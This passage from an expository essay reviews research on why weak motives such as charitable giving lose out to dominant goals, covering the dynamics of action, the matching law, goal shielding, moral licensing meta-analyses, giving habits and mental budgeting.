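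A weak motive can therefore get a lot of time if it is slow to satisfy. Revelle simulated an activity with a cue strength of 2 and a consummatory value of 0.01, alongside one with values of 4 and 0.04. The first had the weaker cue but lasted longer once it began. With the same numbers, Atkinson and Birch's formula gives the first activity twice as much time as the second, even though its instigating force is half as strong.

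Revelle's version of the theory gives both wishes and actions inertia, which removes the need for a delay. Cues strengthen tendencies, tendencies strengthen actions, and incompatible actions inhibit one another. He illustrates this with a newt, which mates underwater but has to surface to breathe. Sometimes the newt can adjust its behaviour to do both. Otherwise the more urgent need temporarily suppresses the other.

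The theory also allows for reluctance. Suppose the surgeon wants to give but dreads the further appeals that a gift will bring. Atkinson and Birch called an inclination not to do something a negaction tendency. It grows under an inhibitory force, but resisting the activity also uses it up, so it eventually levels off, while an unsatisfied wish has no such limit. If her dread levels off at 50 points and her wish grows by one point an hour, the dread delays her first gift by about 50 hours. Slade and Rush (1991), in *Achievement Motivation and the Dynamics of Task Difficulty Choices*, state the general conclusion that no inhibitory force can permanently suppress an activity as long as something keeps prompting it.

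That condition matters because of what happened at the supermarket doors. If nothing prompts the surgeon's wish, *F* is zero. The wish then neither fades nor grows, and it may stay just too weak to act on for the rest of her life.

### Does acting on a motive really weaken it?

The theory's detailed predictions have a mixed record. Slade and Rush had students monitor the instruments of a simulated aircraft and choose, thirteen times, how difficult the next set of trials should be. They compared 66 students driven more by the wish to succeed with 60 driven more by fear of failure. A computer simulation of the theory had predicted that the first group would start with harder tasks, but both groups started at 2.73 on a five-point scale. Both then moved to harder tasks, as predicted, and the first group moved faster. But the second group reached 3.63 by its fourth choice and had dropped back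 to 3.22 by the last.

The assumption that matters most for a weak motive is that acting on a strong motive weakens the strong one. Tuerlinckx, De Boeck and Lens (2002), in *Measuring Needs With the Thematic Apperception Test*, tested this with a task in which people write stories about a series of pictures and psychologists score the stories for themes such as achievement. If expressing a motive weakens it, someone who has just written about achievement should be less likely to do so again for the next picture. The model that fit the stories best left out this effect and assumed that some responses had nothing to do with the person's motive or the picture. The researchers also checked the result for the power and affiliation motives.

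Later researchers have kept the idea. Lang (2014) built a different model in *A dynamic Thurstonian item response theory of motive expression* and fitted it to answers from a survey published in 1957. In *Improving the assessment of implicit motives using IRT*, Runge, Lang and colleagues describe this model as capturing both competition between motives and the weakening of a motive after a person acts on it. However, stories about pictures are very different from decisions about careers and charities. The cycle is easiest to believe for needs like hunger, which clearly grow when neglected. A wish to help strangers might grow in the same way, or a person might get used to not helping.

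### When behaviour divides in proportion to reward

The matching law describes how animals and people divide their behaviour without assuming anything about unsatisfied wishes. Richard Herrnstein reported in 1961 that pigeons with two keys to peck divided their pecks in roughly the same proportion as the food they got from each. Poling, Edwards and colleagues, in *The Matching Law*, call this direct proportionality strict matching. A more general form allows for departures from it:

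log(*B*₁/*B*₂) = *s*·log(*R*₁/*R*₂) + log *b*

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the amounts of behaviour directed at the two options, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rewards obtained from them. The number *s* is sensitivity, or how strongly a difference in rewards affects behaviour. The number *b* is bias, a preference for one option that is unrelated to the rewards, such as a pigeon's preference for the left key. With no bias, *b* is 1 and the last term disappears.

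Suppose one option provides 99 rewards for every reward from the other. At *s* = 1, the weaker option gets 1 percent of behaviour. At *s* = 0.8, it gets about 2.5 percent, because the ratio of 1 to 99 becomes roughly 1 to 39. Researchers call this undermatching. The weaker option gets a larger share when a person is less responsive to differences in reward. The arithmetic is the same as in the CES share formula, with *s* in place of σ.

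How the experimenter delivers the rewards matters a great deal. In most matching experiments, food becomes available at irregular intervals and then waits until the animal collects it. Suppose food arrives at key A once a minute on average and at key B once every 99 minutes. A pigeon that pecks B only once every ten minutes still collects about 95 percent of B's food. The longer the pigeon stays away from B, the more likely food is to be waiting there.

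Now suppose that the food depends only on the number of pecks. Each peck at A has a one in ten chance of producing food, and each peck at B a one in twenty chance, however long the pigeon has been away. Herrnstein argues in *Rational Choice Theory* that behaviour settles when every option still in use provides the same average reward per unit of behaviour. A always averages 0.1 rewards per peck and B 0.05, so these averages can't be equal while the pigeon uses both. The pigeon drifts towards A until it stops pecking at B altogether, which is a corner solution, even though B is half as good as A.

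Whether the surgeon keeps giving therefore depends on whether staying away from charity makes it more rewarding to return. If she cares only about results, it probably doesn't, because a dollar buys about as much malaria treatment whether she last gave yesterday or ten years ago. In that case, if her career always offers more satisfaction per dollar, the matching law predicts that she will stop giving. The warm glow of giving, however, may recover with time. A second gift in January might add little to the good feeling from December, but a gift the following December might feel as good as the first. Friendship seems to work this way too, since a friend she hasn't seen for months has more to tell her.

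### How well people fit the matching law

In *Choice, matching, and human behavior*, Pierce and Epling (1983) reviewed experiments on people and found strong support for the generalised equation. They also noted that most studies had not tested Herrnstein's simpler equation on individuals. As with national giving, a group's average choices can match the rewards even when few of its members' choices do.

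Wearden and Burgess (1982), in *Matching since Baum (1979)*, found that undermatching was the usual result in recent experiments with rats, pigeons and people, though they thought people might be an exception. A larger review by Kollins, Newland and Critchfield (1997) instead found more undermatching in people than in other animals, with median sensitivities of 0.70 and 0.85. When rewards are split 99 to 1, these figures imply that the weaker option gets 3.9 percent of a person's behaviour and 2.0 percent of an animal's.

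The human median is a poor guide to what one person will do. Derenne and Baron (1999), in *Human sensitivity to reinforcement*, a comment on the 1997 review, report that people fitted the law less consistently than other animals and differed more from one another. They call some of the patterns surprising, including lower sensitivity in studies with more controlled conditions. One would expect people to respond more clearly to rewards when there are fewer other influences. Unlike pigeons, people also follow instructions and form theories about what an experimenter wants. A low *s* might reflect confusion about the task more than a lasting tendency to give a weaker option extra time.

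### Goal shielding

A person absorbed in one goal may not think of the alternatives. In *Forgetting all else*, Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski (2002) reported six studies of what they called goal shielding. They reminded participants of one of their own goals and measured how readily other goals came to mind, for instance by how quickly participants recognised words connected with those goals. When people were committed to the active goal, their other goals came to mind less readily, and the effect was stronger in people who were more committed.

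Shielding was stronger for goals that served the same broader purpose as the active goal, and weaker for goals that helped to achieve the active goal. Suppose the surgeon helps the children partly because it makes her feel useful. Her career also makes her feel useful, so working on it should push the children further out of mind than it pushes her piano lessons. If she also expects her charity work to impress the hospital board, that work should stay easier to bring to mind. But shielding would spare it only because it helps her career, and a minor motive that doesn't help the dominant goal gets no such protection.

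Shielding also helped people pursue and reach the active goal. Very successful people might therefore do more of it, although the studies did not test this.

In the dynamics of action, shielding would have a different effect from reluctance. The surgeon's dread of further appeals only delays her gift, because her wish to give keeps growing. But if her absorption in work stops reminders from registering, the instigating force falls and the wish stops growing. A reminder that arrives while she is preparing for an operation may therefore have no effect.

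*Inhibition in goal systems* (McCulloch, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) offers a different explanation based on memory. When people repeatedly recall one item from a set, related items become harder to recall, which is called retrieval-induced forgetting. A goal may fade in the same way because a person keeps thinking about a competing goal, even if no special process protects the competing goal. On either account, the weaker goal is harder to bring to mind, and a well-timed reminder might restore it.

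The main limit of these experiments is their short time scale. They measure small differences in how quickly people respond to words during a laboratory session. If shielding ends when the surgeon leaves the hospital, her wish to help the children is only delayed until the evening. To suppress that wish for years, the dominant goal would have to stay active almost all the time.

### Obsessive passion and extremism

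*When Passion Makes the Heart Grow Colder* (Bélanger, Lafrenière and colleagues, 2013) compares two kinds of passion for an activity. People with a harmonious passion choose the activity freely and fit it in with the rest of their lives. People with an obsessive passion feel an internal pressure to pursue it and find it hard to stop. The researchers found that people with an obsessive passion tended to suppress their other goals, while those with a harmonious passion did not.

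Two surgeons who love their work equally may therefore treat their other motives quite differently. One can think about the children during a free hour, while the other spends it worrying about her next promotion. In *On the Role of Passion for Work in Burnout*, Vallerand, Paquet and colleagues (2010) gave nurses questionnaires and found that those with a more obsessive passion for their work reported more conflict between work and the rest of their lives. This supports the distinction in a real occupation, but it doesn't show whether the passion or the conflict came first. A nurse whose job leaves no time for anything else may come to feel that she can't stop thinking about it.

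Kruglanski, Szumowska and colleagues (2021) extended the idea in *On the Psychology of Extremism*, which defines extremism as a motivational imbalance in which one need becomes so dominant that it overrides a person's other basic concerns. The definition covers extreme diets, dangerous sports and addiction as well as political violence. In a moderate person, each need limits what she will do to satisfy the others. For example, someone who wants to lose weight will not stop eating if she also wants to stay healthy and enjoy dinner with friends, but she may stop if losing weight overrides those two wishes.

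On this account, a weak motive affects more than how a person spends time and money. The surgeon's concern for strangers may lead her to give away two percent of her income, and it may also stop her from exaggerating a trial's results to win a promotion. If her ambition suppressed that concern completely, the children would lose $4,000 a year and her patients would lose a protection against exaggerated results.

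Kruglanski and his co-authors think extremism is rare because most people have several basic needs and can't ignore them for long. This is more encouraging for needs such as food, rest and company than for a wish to help distant strangers, because the surgeon will become hungry or lonely if she neglects herself but suffers no comparable consequence if she neglects the strangers. The article presents a theory that draws together many earlier findings, so there is no single experiment to replicate. The theory is difficult to test partly because we often recognise an imbalance by the extreme behaviour it is supposed to explain.

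### The hurried seminary students

In the best-known experiment on this subject, the dominant goal was only to get to another building on time. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk there and give a short talk. Some were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured man whom two others have passed by. The rest were to talk about jobs for seminary graduates. The researchers had a man slump in a doorway along the route, coughing and groaning as each student passed.

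Before the students left, the researchers told some that they were already late, some that the assistant was ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. The numbers below are calculated from the published percentages for the forty students analyzed.

| Condition | Offered help | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Little hurry | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Some hurry | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| Great hurry | 1 of 10 | 10% |
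| Talk on the Good Samaritan | 10 of 19 | 53% |
| Talk on jobs | 6 of 21 | 29% |

The fall from 63 to 10 percent is large, but it comes from only eighteen people. If one more hurried student had stopped, the rate in that group would have doubled. Because the group had only ten students, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. By an exact test on the two extreme groups, a result at least this unlikely would occur about 4 percent of the time if hurry made no difference. So the experiment is reasonable evidence that hurry reduces helping, but it doesn't give a good estimate of the size of the effect.

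Students who were about to discuss the parable of the Good Samaritan helped almost twice as often as the others. Darley and Batson did not find this difference statistically significant, and textbooks often say that thinking about the parable made no difference. In *Does the Good Samaritan Parable Increase Helping?*, Greenwald (1975) reanalysed the data with Bayesian methods, which compare how well the data fit each hypothesis. He concluded that the data supported an effect of the parable better than no effect. A reminder of a person's values may therefore make her more likely to act on a weaker motive, even when she is busy.

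It is harder to establish why the hurried students walked past. Darley and Batson thought that some had not seen the scene as requiring a moral decision, which resembles goal shielding. Others arrived at the second building looking anxious, as if they had noticed the man and felt torn. The hurried students had also promised to help the researcher, who was waiting for them, so stopping for the man meant letting the researcher down.

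Batson, Cochran and colleagues (1978) tested this second explanation in *Failure to Help When in a Hurry*. They sent forty male students to another building and varied whether they were late and how much the researcher needed them. Students who were late and believed the researcher needed them seldom stopped to help. Those who were late but believed their participation was not essential were much more likely to help. This supports the original finding but suggests that hurry mattered mainly when someone else was relying on the student. The groups were again small, and neither experiment shows that a personal ambition would have the same effect as a promise to another person.

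### The working weeks of chief executives

In *How CEOs Manage Time*, Porter and Nohria (2018) studied people whose work could easily fill every waking hour. They followed 27 chief executives, mostly of very large companies, for thirteen weeks each. Assistants recorded the executives' time in fifteen-minute blocks, including evenings and weekends. This is much more reliable than asking busy people to remember their week.

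The executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week. They did some work on 79 percent of weekend days and 70 percent of vacation days. They slept 6.9 hours a night, so work took up just over half of their waking time. On a typical day they had about six waking hours away from work. They spent roughly half of those with their families and about two hours on things like television, reading and hobbies.

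The executives' work spread into time that most people keep free, but did not take all of that time. People need rest more urgently the longer they go without it, and families complain when neglected, so both fit the idea that competing demands grow stronger the longer they wait. But Porter and Nohria also found that most of the executives were very disciplined about time with their families, so rules that reserve time may explain part of the result.

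The study provides much less evidence about minor motives, because family is not a minor motive for most people, and two hours of television may help an executive work better the next day. The category closest to helping strangers was "other outside commitments", which took up 9 percent of working time, or about 5.6 hours a week. It combined community and philanthropic activities with service on other boards, industry groups, the media and government. Helping strangers must therefore have taken less than 5.6 hours, and some of that help was probably good for the company's reputation.

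Averages over thirteen weeks also can't show whether each executive kept up these activities every week or dropped them during a crisis and returned to them later. The 27 executives had all reached top positions and agreed to have their time recorded. An executive with an obsessive passion for work might have been less willing to let a researcher see how little time she spent at home.

### When a weak motive is only delayed, and when it is lost

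In the dynamics of action, a weak motive's chance of being acted on depends heavily on whether the dominant goal can be satisfied, even temporarily. In the earlier example, career work had a consummatory value of 0.1, and the surgeon volunteered after about ten hours. If the value were 0.001, career work would hardly reduce her wish to do more of it. Starting with both tendencies at zero, she would work on her career for about 9,000 hours before volunteering, which is just over a year even if she never slept. At a value of zero, she would never volunteer, because the career tendency would keep growing by nine points an hour and the wish to volunteer by only one.

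How long a motive can be delayed before it has no effect depends on how long the chance to act on it lasts. A motive delayed by 9,000 hours still has a positive share in theory, but the clinic may close before then. The seminary students had only a few seconds. If one of them had felt sorry an hour later and gone back, the man would have been gone. The need for malaria treatment continues from year to year, so the surgeon has more chances to help, though not to help the same children.

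A weak motive also needs something to keep prompting it. A surgeon who is too busy to give to charity in December may just give late if she gets another letter in March. But if she cancels the letters because they distract her from her work, or is so absorbed that she stops noticing them, her wish to give stops growing. The wish may still be there twenty years later, and she might act on it at once if someone reminded her, but until then her bank statements would show no more donations than those of someone who had never cared.

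If a motive is only delayed, people should later make up for some of what they didn't do. In the dynamics of action, a wish that has grown for longer takes longer to satisfy, so a donor who skips a year should tend to give more the next time. The survey of American families shows no sign of this, since occasional donors gave less than regular donors even in the years when they gave. But that comparison is between different people. A better test would follow the same donors through an unusually demanding year and see whether they later made up the gifts they had missed.

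## Whether one good act makes the next less likely

Suppose the surgeon sends the clinic $4,000 in December, and in January a colleague asks her to sponsor a run for cancer research. She might refuse because she feels she has already done her part. Psychologists call this moral licensing, which means behaving less well because of an earlier good act. Or she might agree because the gift has made her think of herself as someone who gives, which psychologists call moral consistency.

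If licensing is common, a minor motive partly undermines itself, because each gift makes the next one smaller or less likely. But people who act on a weak motive once are more likely to do so again if consistency is common.

### Credits and credentials

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes two explanations of licensing. In the first, moral credits, a good act works like a bank deposit. It raises the surgeon's opinion of how moral she is, and once that opinion is above the level she finds comfortable, she can do something worse and still feel like a decent person.

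In the other explanation, moral credentials, a good act changes how a person interprets what they do next. A manager who has just hired a woman can prefer a man for the next job and see the choice as a judgment about the candidates. He has evidence that he isn't sexist, so he doesn't think he is doing anything wrong.

Either explanation could account for the surgeon refusing her colleague in January, but they differ if she pads an expense claim instead. Moral credit from the malaria gift could offset the padded claim. The gift couldn't serve as a credential, because it isn't evidence of her honesty and so can't make a false claim look innocent. Credentials should work only when the two acts are of the same kind and the later one is open to interpretation.

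Self-perception theory, the usual explanation of consistency, begins much like the credentials account. People infer what they are like from what they have done, so the surgeon takes her December gift as evidence that she is generous. But according to this theory, she will then try to live up to that view of herself. Since the gift could plausibly make her either more or less likely to give again, experiments are needed to settle the question.

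### Monin and Miller's cement company

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, gave about 200 Princeton students an anonymous two-page survey. One group first judged whether five statements about "most" women were right or wrong, for example that most women are not really smart. A second group judged the same statements about "some" women, which were harder to reject. A third group saw no statements. Students disagreed with an average of 4.15 of the "most" statements and 2.49 of the "some" statements, so the "most" version gave them more chances to show that they weren't sexist.

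Everyone then imagined managing a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen. They rated whether the job suited one sex better, on a scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 meant much better for men. Men averaged 5.1 if they had seen the "most" statements, 4.4 if they had seen the "some" statements, and 4.6 if they had seen none. Women averaged 4.3 or 4.4 in every group. Monin and Miller had not expected this difference between the sexes, and they suggest that the "most" statements may have insulted the women.

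The researchers also tested whether just reading blatantly sexist statements had made the men more sexist. They asked another 39 men to rate how ambiguous the statements were, without agreeing or disagreeing. Reading the statements this way did not affect their answers about the job.

In the second experiment, students who first had the chance to pick a woman or an African American for one job were more likely to favour a man or a white person for another. In the third, people with credentials were more willing to express a politically incorrect opinion, even to an audience unaware of those credentials.

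None of the experiments involved giving anything up for someone else. Monin and Miller think their participants already held these opinions and became less afraid of looking prejudiced, to themselves or to others. Losing that fear is quite different from a donor caring less about children with malaria because she helped them last month.

### What the effect sizes mean

Researchers usually report the size of licensing as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group differ. Suppose surgeons like ours give $4,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2,000. If a recent good deed reduced their giving by a *d* of 0.31, they would give $620 less on average. If we picked one surgeon at random from each group, the one who had done the good deed would give less about 59 percent of the time, compared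 with 50 percent if the deed made no difference. Some researchers report Hedges' *g*, which is nearly the same but adjusts for small samples.

The figure of 0.31 comes from *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015), which combined 91 studies with a total of 7,397 participants. A study needs about 330 people to detect an effect of that size four times out of five, but the average study had 81. Published studies also tended to find larger effects than unpublished ones.

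The same researchers had already failed to reproduce licensing. In an earlier experiment by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin, people who wrote about themselves using words like "generous" then gave less to charity, with a *d* of about 0.6, but each group had only 14 to 17 people. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues, 2014) reports new attempts with 105, 150 and 940 participants, none of which found licensing. The average *d* across the old and new studies was 0.07. Roughly half of the new participants had not written about their own traits as instructed, but excluding them did not produce a licensing effect either.

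Attempts to repeat Monin and Miller's experiments have also been disappointing. Ferguson and colleagues report that a project across many laboratories found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. *Licensing via Credentials* (2024), by Xiao and colleagues, is a registered report, meaning reviewers accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. FORRT's *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists it as a failed replication and quotes its finding of "no support for a consistent moral credential effect".

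### Correcting for missing studies

A small study can reach statistical significance only if it finds a large effect. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will overestimate the effect, and so will an average of published studies. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, applied two corrections for this bias to a larger collection of studies. They first had to fix errors in the data. For example, one effect of about 0.5 had been entered twice, as 3.2 and 3.5. After these fixes, they had 76 effects averaging 0.27.

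One correction, called PET-PEESE, draws a line through the studies, with each study's effect plotted against its standard error, which measures how imprecise the study is. The line is then extended to a standard error of zero, where an imaginary study would be so large that chance played no part. Kuper and Bott's line was:

expected effect = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error

For two equal groups with *N* people in total, the standard error of *d* is about 2/√*N*. A study with 81 people has a standard error of 0.22, so the line predicts an effect of 0.25. For an extremely large study, it predicts −0.05, which is a very slight tendency towards consistency.

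The other correction, a selection model, estimates how much less likely a study is to appear if its result isn't significant, then adjusts for the studies that are probably missing. It gave an estimate of 0.18. The two methods disagree partly because each has known weaknesses. PET-PEESE can correct too much, and the selection model's estimate depends on what counts as significant. When Kuper and Bott used a looser threshold, which fits how some of these researchers had reported borderline results, that estimate fell to about 0.05 or less.

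Effects between 0.06 and 0.16 fall within the margin of error of both methods, including the 0.15 from the many-laboratory replication. In the surgeons' case, an effect of 0.15 would be $300 out of $4,000.

### Doing harm and failing to help

Ferguson and colleagues thought that earlier reviews had made licensing look more common by including only studies whose researchers had predicted it. Their analysis combines 217 effects from 31,242 people, whether or not the researchers had predicted licensing. They also distinguish between two effects licensing could have, which are leading someone to do more bad things, such as cheating, and leading someone to do fewer good things, such as giving to charity.

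Ferguson and her co-authors found reliable licensing only in studies that measured bad acts, with an effect of 0.25. In studies that measured good acts, an earlier good deed did not reliably reduce later ones. This is close to the opposite of what both theories predict, since people find it easier to excuse a failure to help than an outright wrong. They acknowledge that current theories can't readily explain the result.

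For a minor motive, this result is more reassuring than the overall average. The surgeon's share depends on giving, which is a good act, and there is no reliable evidence here that her last gift reduces it. A good deed might make her slightly more willing to exaggerate a trial's results, which would hurt her patients but not affect the clinic's income.

Good deeds reliably led to more good deeds in foot-in-the-door studies, in which a researcher makes a small request and then a larger one. In one such experiment, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. The average effect across these studies was 0.44 in the direction of consistency. Social pressure may explain some of this effect, since it is awkward to refuse someone just after agreeing to help.

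### Whether anyone is watching

A more recent analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025), offers a reason why some studies find licensing and others don't. It combined 115 experiments with a total of 21,770 participants. Two coders recorded whether anyone could see what each participant chose. Participants counted as unobserved if they were alone at a computer, partly observed if they were in a shared laboratory or classroom, and observed if they answered directly to the experimenter.

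The researchers expected more licensing among people who were observed. Keeping a reputation for decency takes less effort than building one, so someone who has just behaved well in front of others can relax a little. If licensing came only from people's private opinion of themselves, an audience should make little difference.

To correct for publication bias without relying on a single method, Rotella and colleagues averaged 36 statistical models. Half of the models assume that licensing exists and half that it doesn't. Half also allow the true effect to differ between studies. Each of the four combinations has nine versions, one that assumes no publication bias and eight that adjust for it in different ways, including the two approaches that Kuper and Bott used. Models that fit the data better count for more in the average.

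As a rough check, the fifth column below shows the effect that Kuper and Bott's line would predict from the studies' average size alone if the true effect were about zero.

| Who could see | Effects | People | Average before correction | Predicted from study size | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others nearby | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
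| Experimenter or others, directly | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

In the first two rows, small studies and publication bias could account for the whole effect. Both analyses include many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but the result agrees with the more elaborate correction. In the last row, the same kind of bias would explain only about half of the effect.

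An effect of 0.51 would be large in practice. The surgeons would give about $1,020 less on average after a good deed, and a surgeon who had done one would give less than a surgeon who had not about 64 percent of the time. With an effect of −0.01, they would give $20 more.

The evidence for 0.51 is thin, however. It rests on eleven effects from 546 people, and the plausible range runs from 0 to 0.79. The data are about nine times as likely if licensing occurs under observation as if it doesn't, so someone who started at even odds should now be about 90 percent confident that it does. But with so few effects, no method can estimate very well how many unsuccessful studies are missing. The article gives inconsistent figures for the strength of the evidence when people weren't observed. Starting from even odds, one figure implies a 10 percent chance that licensing occurs, and another implies 26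 percent.

The original experimenters also didn't randomly assign people to be observed, so the observed studies may differ from the others in some other way. Monin and Miller's third experiment doesn't fit the reputation account well either, because its audience knew nothing of the participants' earlier good behaviour. But Kuper and Bott list only 21 participants for that experiment, so it is weak evidence. A better test would randomly assign many people to have an audience or not, and keep the same audience for both acts.

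If Rotella and colleagues are right, licensing mostly affects giving that people do for their reputation. Suppose the surgeon makes her December gift at a dinner in front of the hospital board. When the chairman asks her to support another cause in January, she has already shown that she is generous, so refusing would do her reputation little harm. If she instead gives alone at home because she wants the children to get treatment, the December gift should have almost no effect on whether she gives again in January.

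### Evidence that giving becomes a habit

People who gave last year are more likely to give this year, but this could be because giving becomes a habit or because some people care more than others. The survey of American families can't separate the two explanations. To show a habit, researchers need something that makes a person give once but would not otherwise affect her later giving.

Meer (2013), in *The Habit Of Giving*, used a university's records of gifts from former students to test whether giving when young makes people more likely to give when older. Graduates give more when the university's sports teams do well, and recent graduates also give more if a former roommate asks them. Neither should have much effect on whether they give many years later, except through the earlier gift. Meer found strong evidence that giving when young does make later giving more likely, but no such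 evidence that larger early gifts lead to larger later ones. The method would overstate the habit if a winning season made graduates permanently fonder of the university, or if the same roommate kept asking.

Grunewald, Oslislo and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Charitable Giving*, studied more than 127,000 people who gave monthly to an international charity in Germany, with records of 7.6 million donations over six years. They describe past giving as building up "virtue capital", which could be warm glow, a better self-image or a better reputation. This capital grows with each gift and wears away with time:

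capital next month = δ × capital this month + this month's gift

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1. The more capital a donor has, the more satisfaction she gets from giving again. Refusing a request also reduces the capital, so the model predicts that people who give will tend to keep giving and people who refuse will tend to keep refusing.

The charity sent some letters asking donors to raise their monthly amount and others asking for a single extra gift, such as after a disaster. Administrative constraints determined when each donor got a letter, so the researchers could compare otherwise similar people who had and had not recently received an appeal. A request for a higher monthly amount raised monthly giving by an average of €0.19, from about €16. The increase was 32 percent smaller if an appeal for a single gift had arrived one to four months earlier.

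Donors who had answered the earlier appeal letter raised their monthly amount by nearly four times as much as donors who had not received one. Those who had ignored the letter raised theirs by less than half as much as donors who had not received one. These figures fit the overall drop of 32 percent only if between one in twenty and one in five recipients answered the letter. The effect of ignoring the letter had largely gone after three months, while the effect of answering it lasted through the four months studied.

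Licensing predicts the reverse, since people who had just made an extra gift should have felt entitled to refuse the next request. The timing of the letters was close to random, but donors decided whether to answer, and someone who had just got a promotion might both send an extra gift and raise her monthly amount. Grunewald and colleagues point out that the groups followed similar trends before the appeal, which makes lasting differences between donors a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a recent change. Irritation could also explain why people who ignored one letter were less receptive to another soon afterwards. The study therefore gives strong evidence that one appeal affects how people respond to the next, but weaker evidence that giving itself makes people give again.

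*Dynamic Charitable Giving* also cites other research that found habits of giving. One example is *Oops!... I Did It Again* (Bruhin, Goette and colleagues, 2020), which used a field experiment and a natural experiment.

### A two percent share over several years

Suppose the surgeon normally gives two percent of her income, but in one year the clinic has an emergency and she gives four. A simple rule for what happens next is:

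share this year = 2% + *h* × (last year's share − 2%)

The number *h* is how much of an unusual year carries over into the next. It is negative under licensing and positive under habit. The values used here are only illustrative.

| Year | Licensing (*h* = −0.5) | No carry-over (*h* = 0) | Habit (*h* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 1.75% | 2% | 2.25% |
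| 5 | 2.13% | 2% | 2.13% |
| 6 | 1.94% | 2% | 2.06% |

Her share returns to two percent in every case. On an income of $200,000, the extra $4,000 she gave in the emergency raises her total giving in the long run by about $2,700 under licensing and $8,000 under habit. If she had skipped a year instead, the clinic would lose less under licensing, because she would give three percent the next year to make up for it. Under habit she would give only one percent the next year, and the clinic would eventually lose $8,000 because of one missed gift of $4,000.

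Licensing of this strength is probably unrealistic. If surgeons' shares have a standard deviation of one percentage point, even the effect of 0.51 under observation would lower the share from 2 to about 1.5 percent, and without observation the share would hardly change. The experiments usually measure the second act soon after the first, so they provide little evidence on whether licensing would last until the following December.

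Meer found that people form a habit of giving, but not of giving a particular amount, so it may be more realistic to let a gift in one year change the chance of another. In each row below, the surgeon gives in three years out of four. If she gives 2.67 percent of her income in those years, she again averages two percent.

| | Chance of giving after a year with a gift | Chance after a year without | Average run of giving | Average gap |
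|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 70% | 90% | 3.3 years | 1.1 years |
| No carry-over | 75% | 75% | 4 years | 1.3 years |
| Habit | 90% | 30% | 10 years | 3.3 years |

If she gives out of habit, the clinic can count on her for ten years at a time, but when she stops, it typically loses her for more than three years. An interruption such as a move or a demanding new job therefore harms the clinic more than it would if she decided afresh each year.

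A habit like this also wouldn't keep the share she gives steady as she got richer, because it makes her likely to give again but not to give a larger amount.

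## Budgets, pledges and fixed percentages that protect a minor motive

Suppose the surgeon sets up a standing order in January that moves two percent of each month's pay into an account for charity. Her wish to help the children competes with her career once, when she sets up the order. For the rest of the year she only has to decide which charities get the money.

Without the account, she might consider giving $333 at the end of each month but do so only when nothing at work needs the money, perhaps one month in four. She would then give about $1,000 a year, or half a percent of her income, even though she cares just as much. The standing order also sends the money when she is too absorbed in her job to think about the children, and when no volunteer comes to ask.

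Another advantage of a percentage over a fixed amount is that it rises with income. If her salary doubles, the transfer doubles too, so her income elasticity of giving is exactly 1. That would remain true even if her salary grew a thousandfold, as long as she never changed the standing order. But she can cancel it in a minute, and she may be more tempted to when two percent is $4 million. How well a rule protects a weak motive therefore depends on what keeps people from changing it.

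### Mental budgets

A mental budget is money a person treats as reserved for one purpose, though she could spend it on anything. *Mental Budgeting and Consumer Decisions* (Heath and Soll, 1996) reports three studies suggesting that people set such budgets and track their spending against them. In one study, as the economist Richard Thaler later described it, people imagined having spent $50 that week on either a basketball game or a parking fine. Those who imagined the game were less willing to buy a theatre ticket, because the game had used up money for entertainment.

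Budgets can also hold spending down. People set them before they know what will come up, so they may reserve too little and then refuse something they would value. In *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (Heath, 1995), people who had already put money into something cut back when they should have continued, apparently because they had reached the limit of their budget. If the surgeon has given away her $4,000 by November, she may refuse an emergency appeal from the clinic while still spending freely on restaurants. Her refusal would look like moral licensing, but it would come from a budget that resets in January.

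Dividing money into more accounts seems to make it harder to spend. Soman and Cheema, in *Earmarking and Partitioning*, found that people on low incomes saved more when the researchers split their earmarked money between two accounts instead of keeping it in one. A visual reminder of the savings goal also helped. But across seven studies with 8,667 participants, Yin and Sharif (2024) found that people spent more readily from an account they had already used than from an untouched one with the same balance. The same was true when they gave to charity. So if the surgeon borrows from her charity account once to pay for a conference, she may find it easier to do so again.

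### Budgets for charity

*The Role of Mental Budgeting in Philanthropic Decision-Making* (2013) is based on long interviews with donors in the United States and Canada. The donors kept mental budgets for charity, but they also charged gifts to other budgets and could adjust the limits. For example, the surgeon might count a ticket to a charity dinner as entertainment and leave her $4,000 untouched. This flexibility lets her give more than she planned, but it also lets her spend the charity money on something else.

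A budget can limit how much people give, but they may not apply it to a gift that seems exceptional. *Framing Charitable Donations as Exceptional Expenses Increases Giving* (Sussman, Sharma and Alter) reports five laboratory and field experiments in which the same donation was described as either a common or an unusual expense. People gave more when the donation seemed unusual, and thought less about its effect on their budget.

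The source of the money matters too. *Mental accounts and the marginal propensity to give* (2019) describes a dictator game in which people received a windfall, earned money through a task, or did both.

| Source of the extra token | Share given, one source of income | Share given, both sources |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall | 14% | 2% |
| Earned | 5% | 1% |

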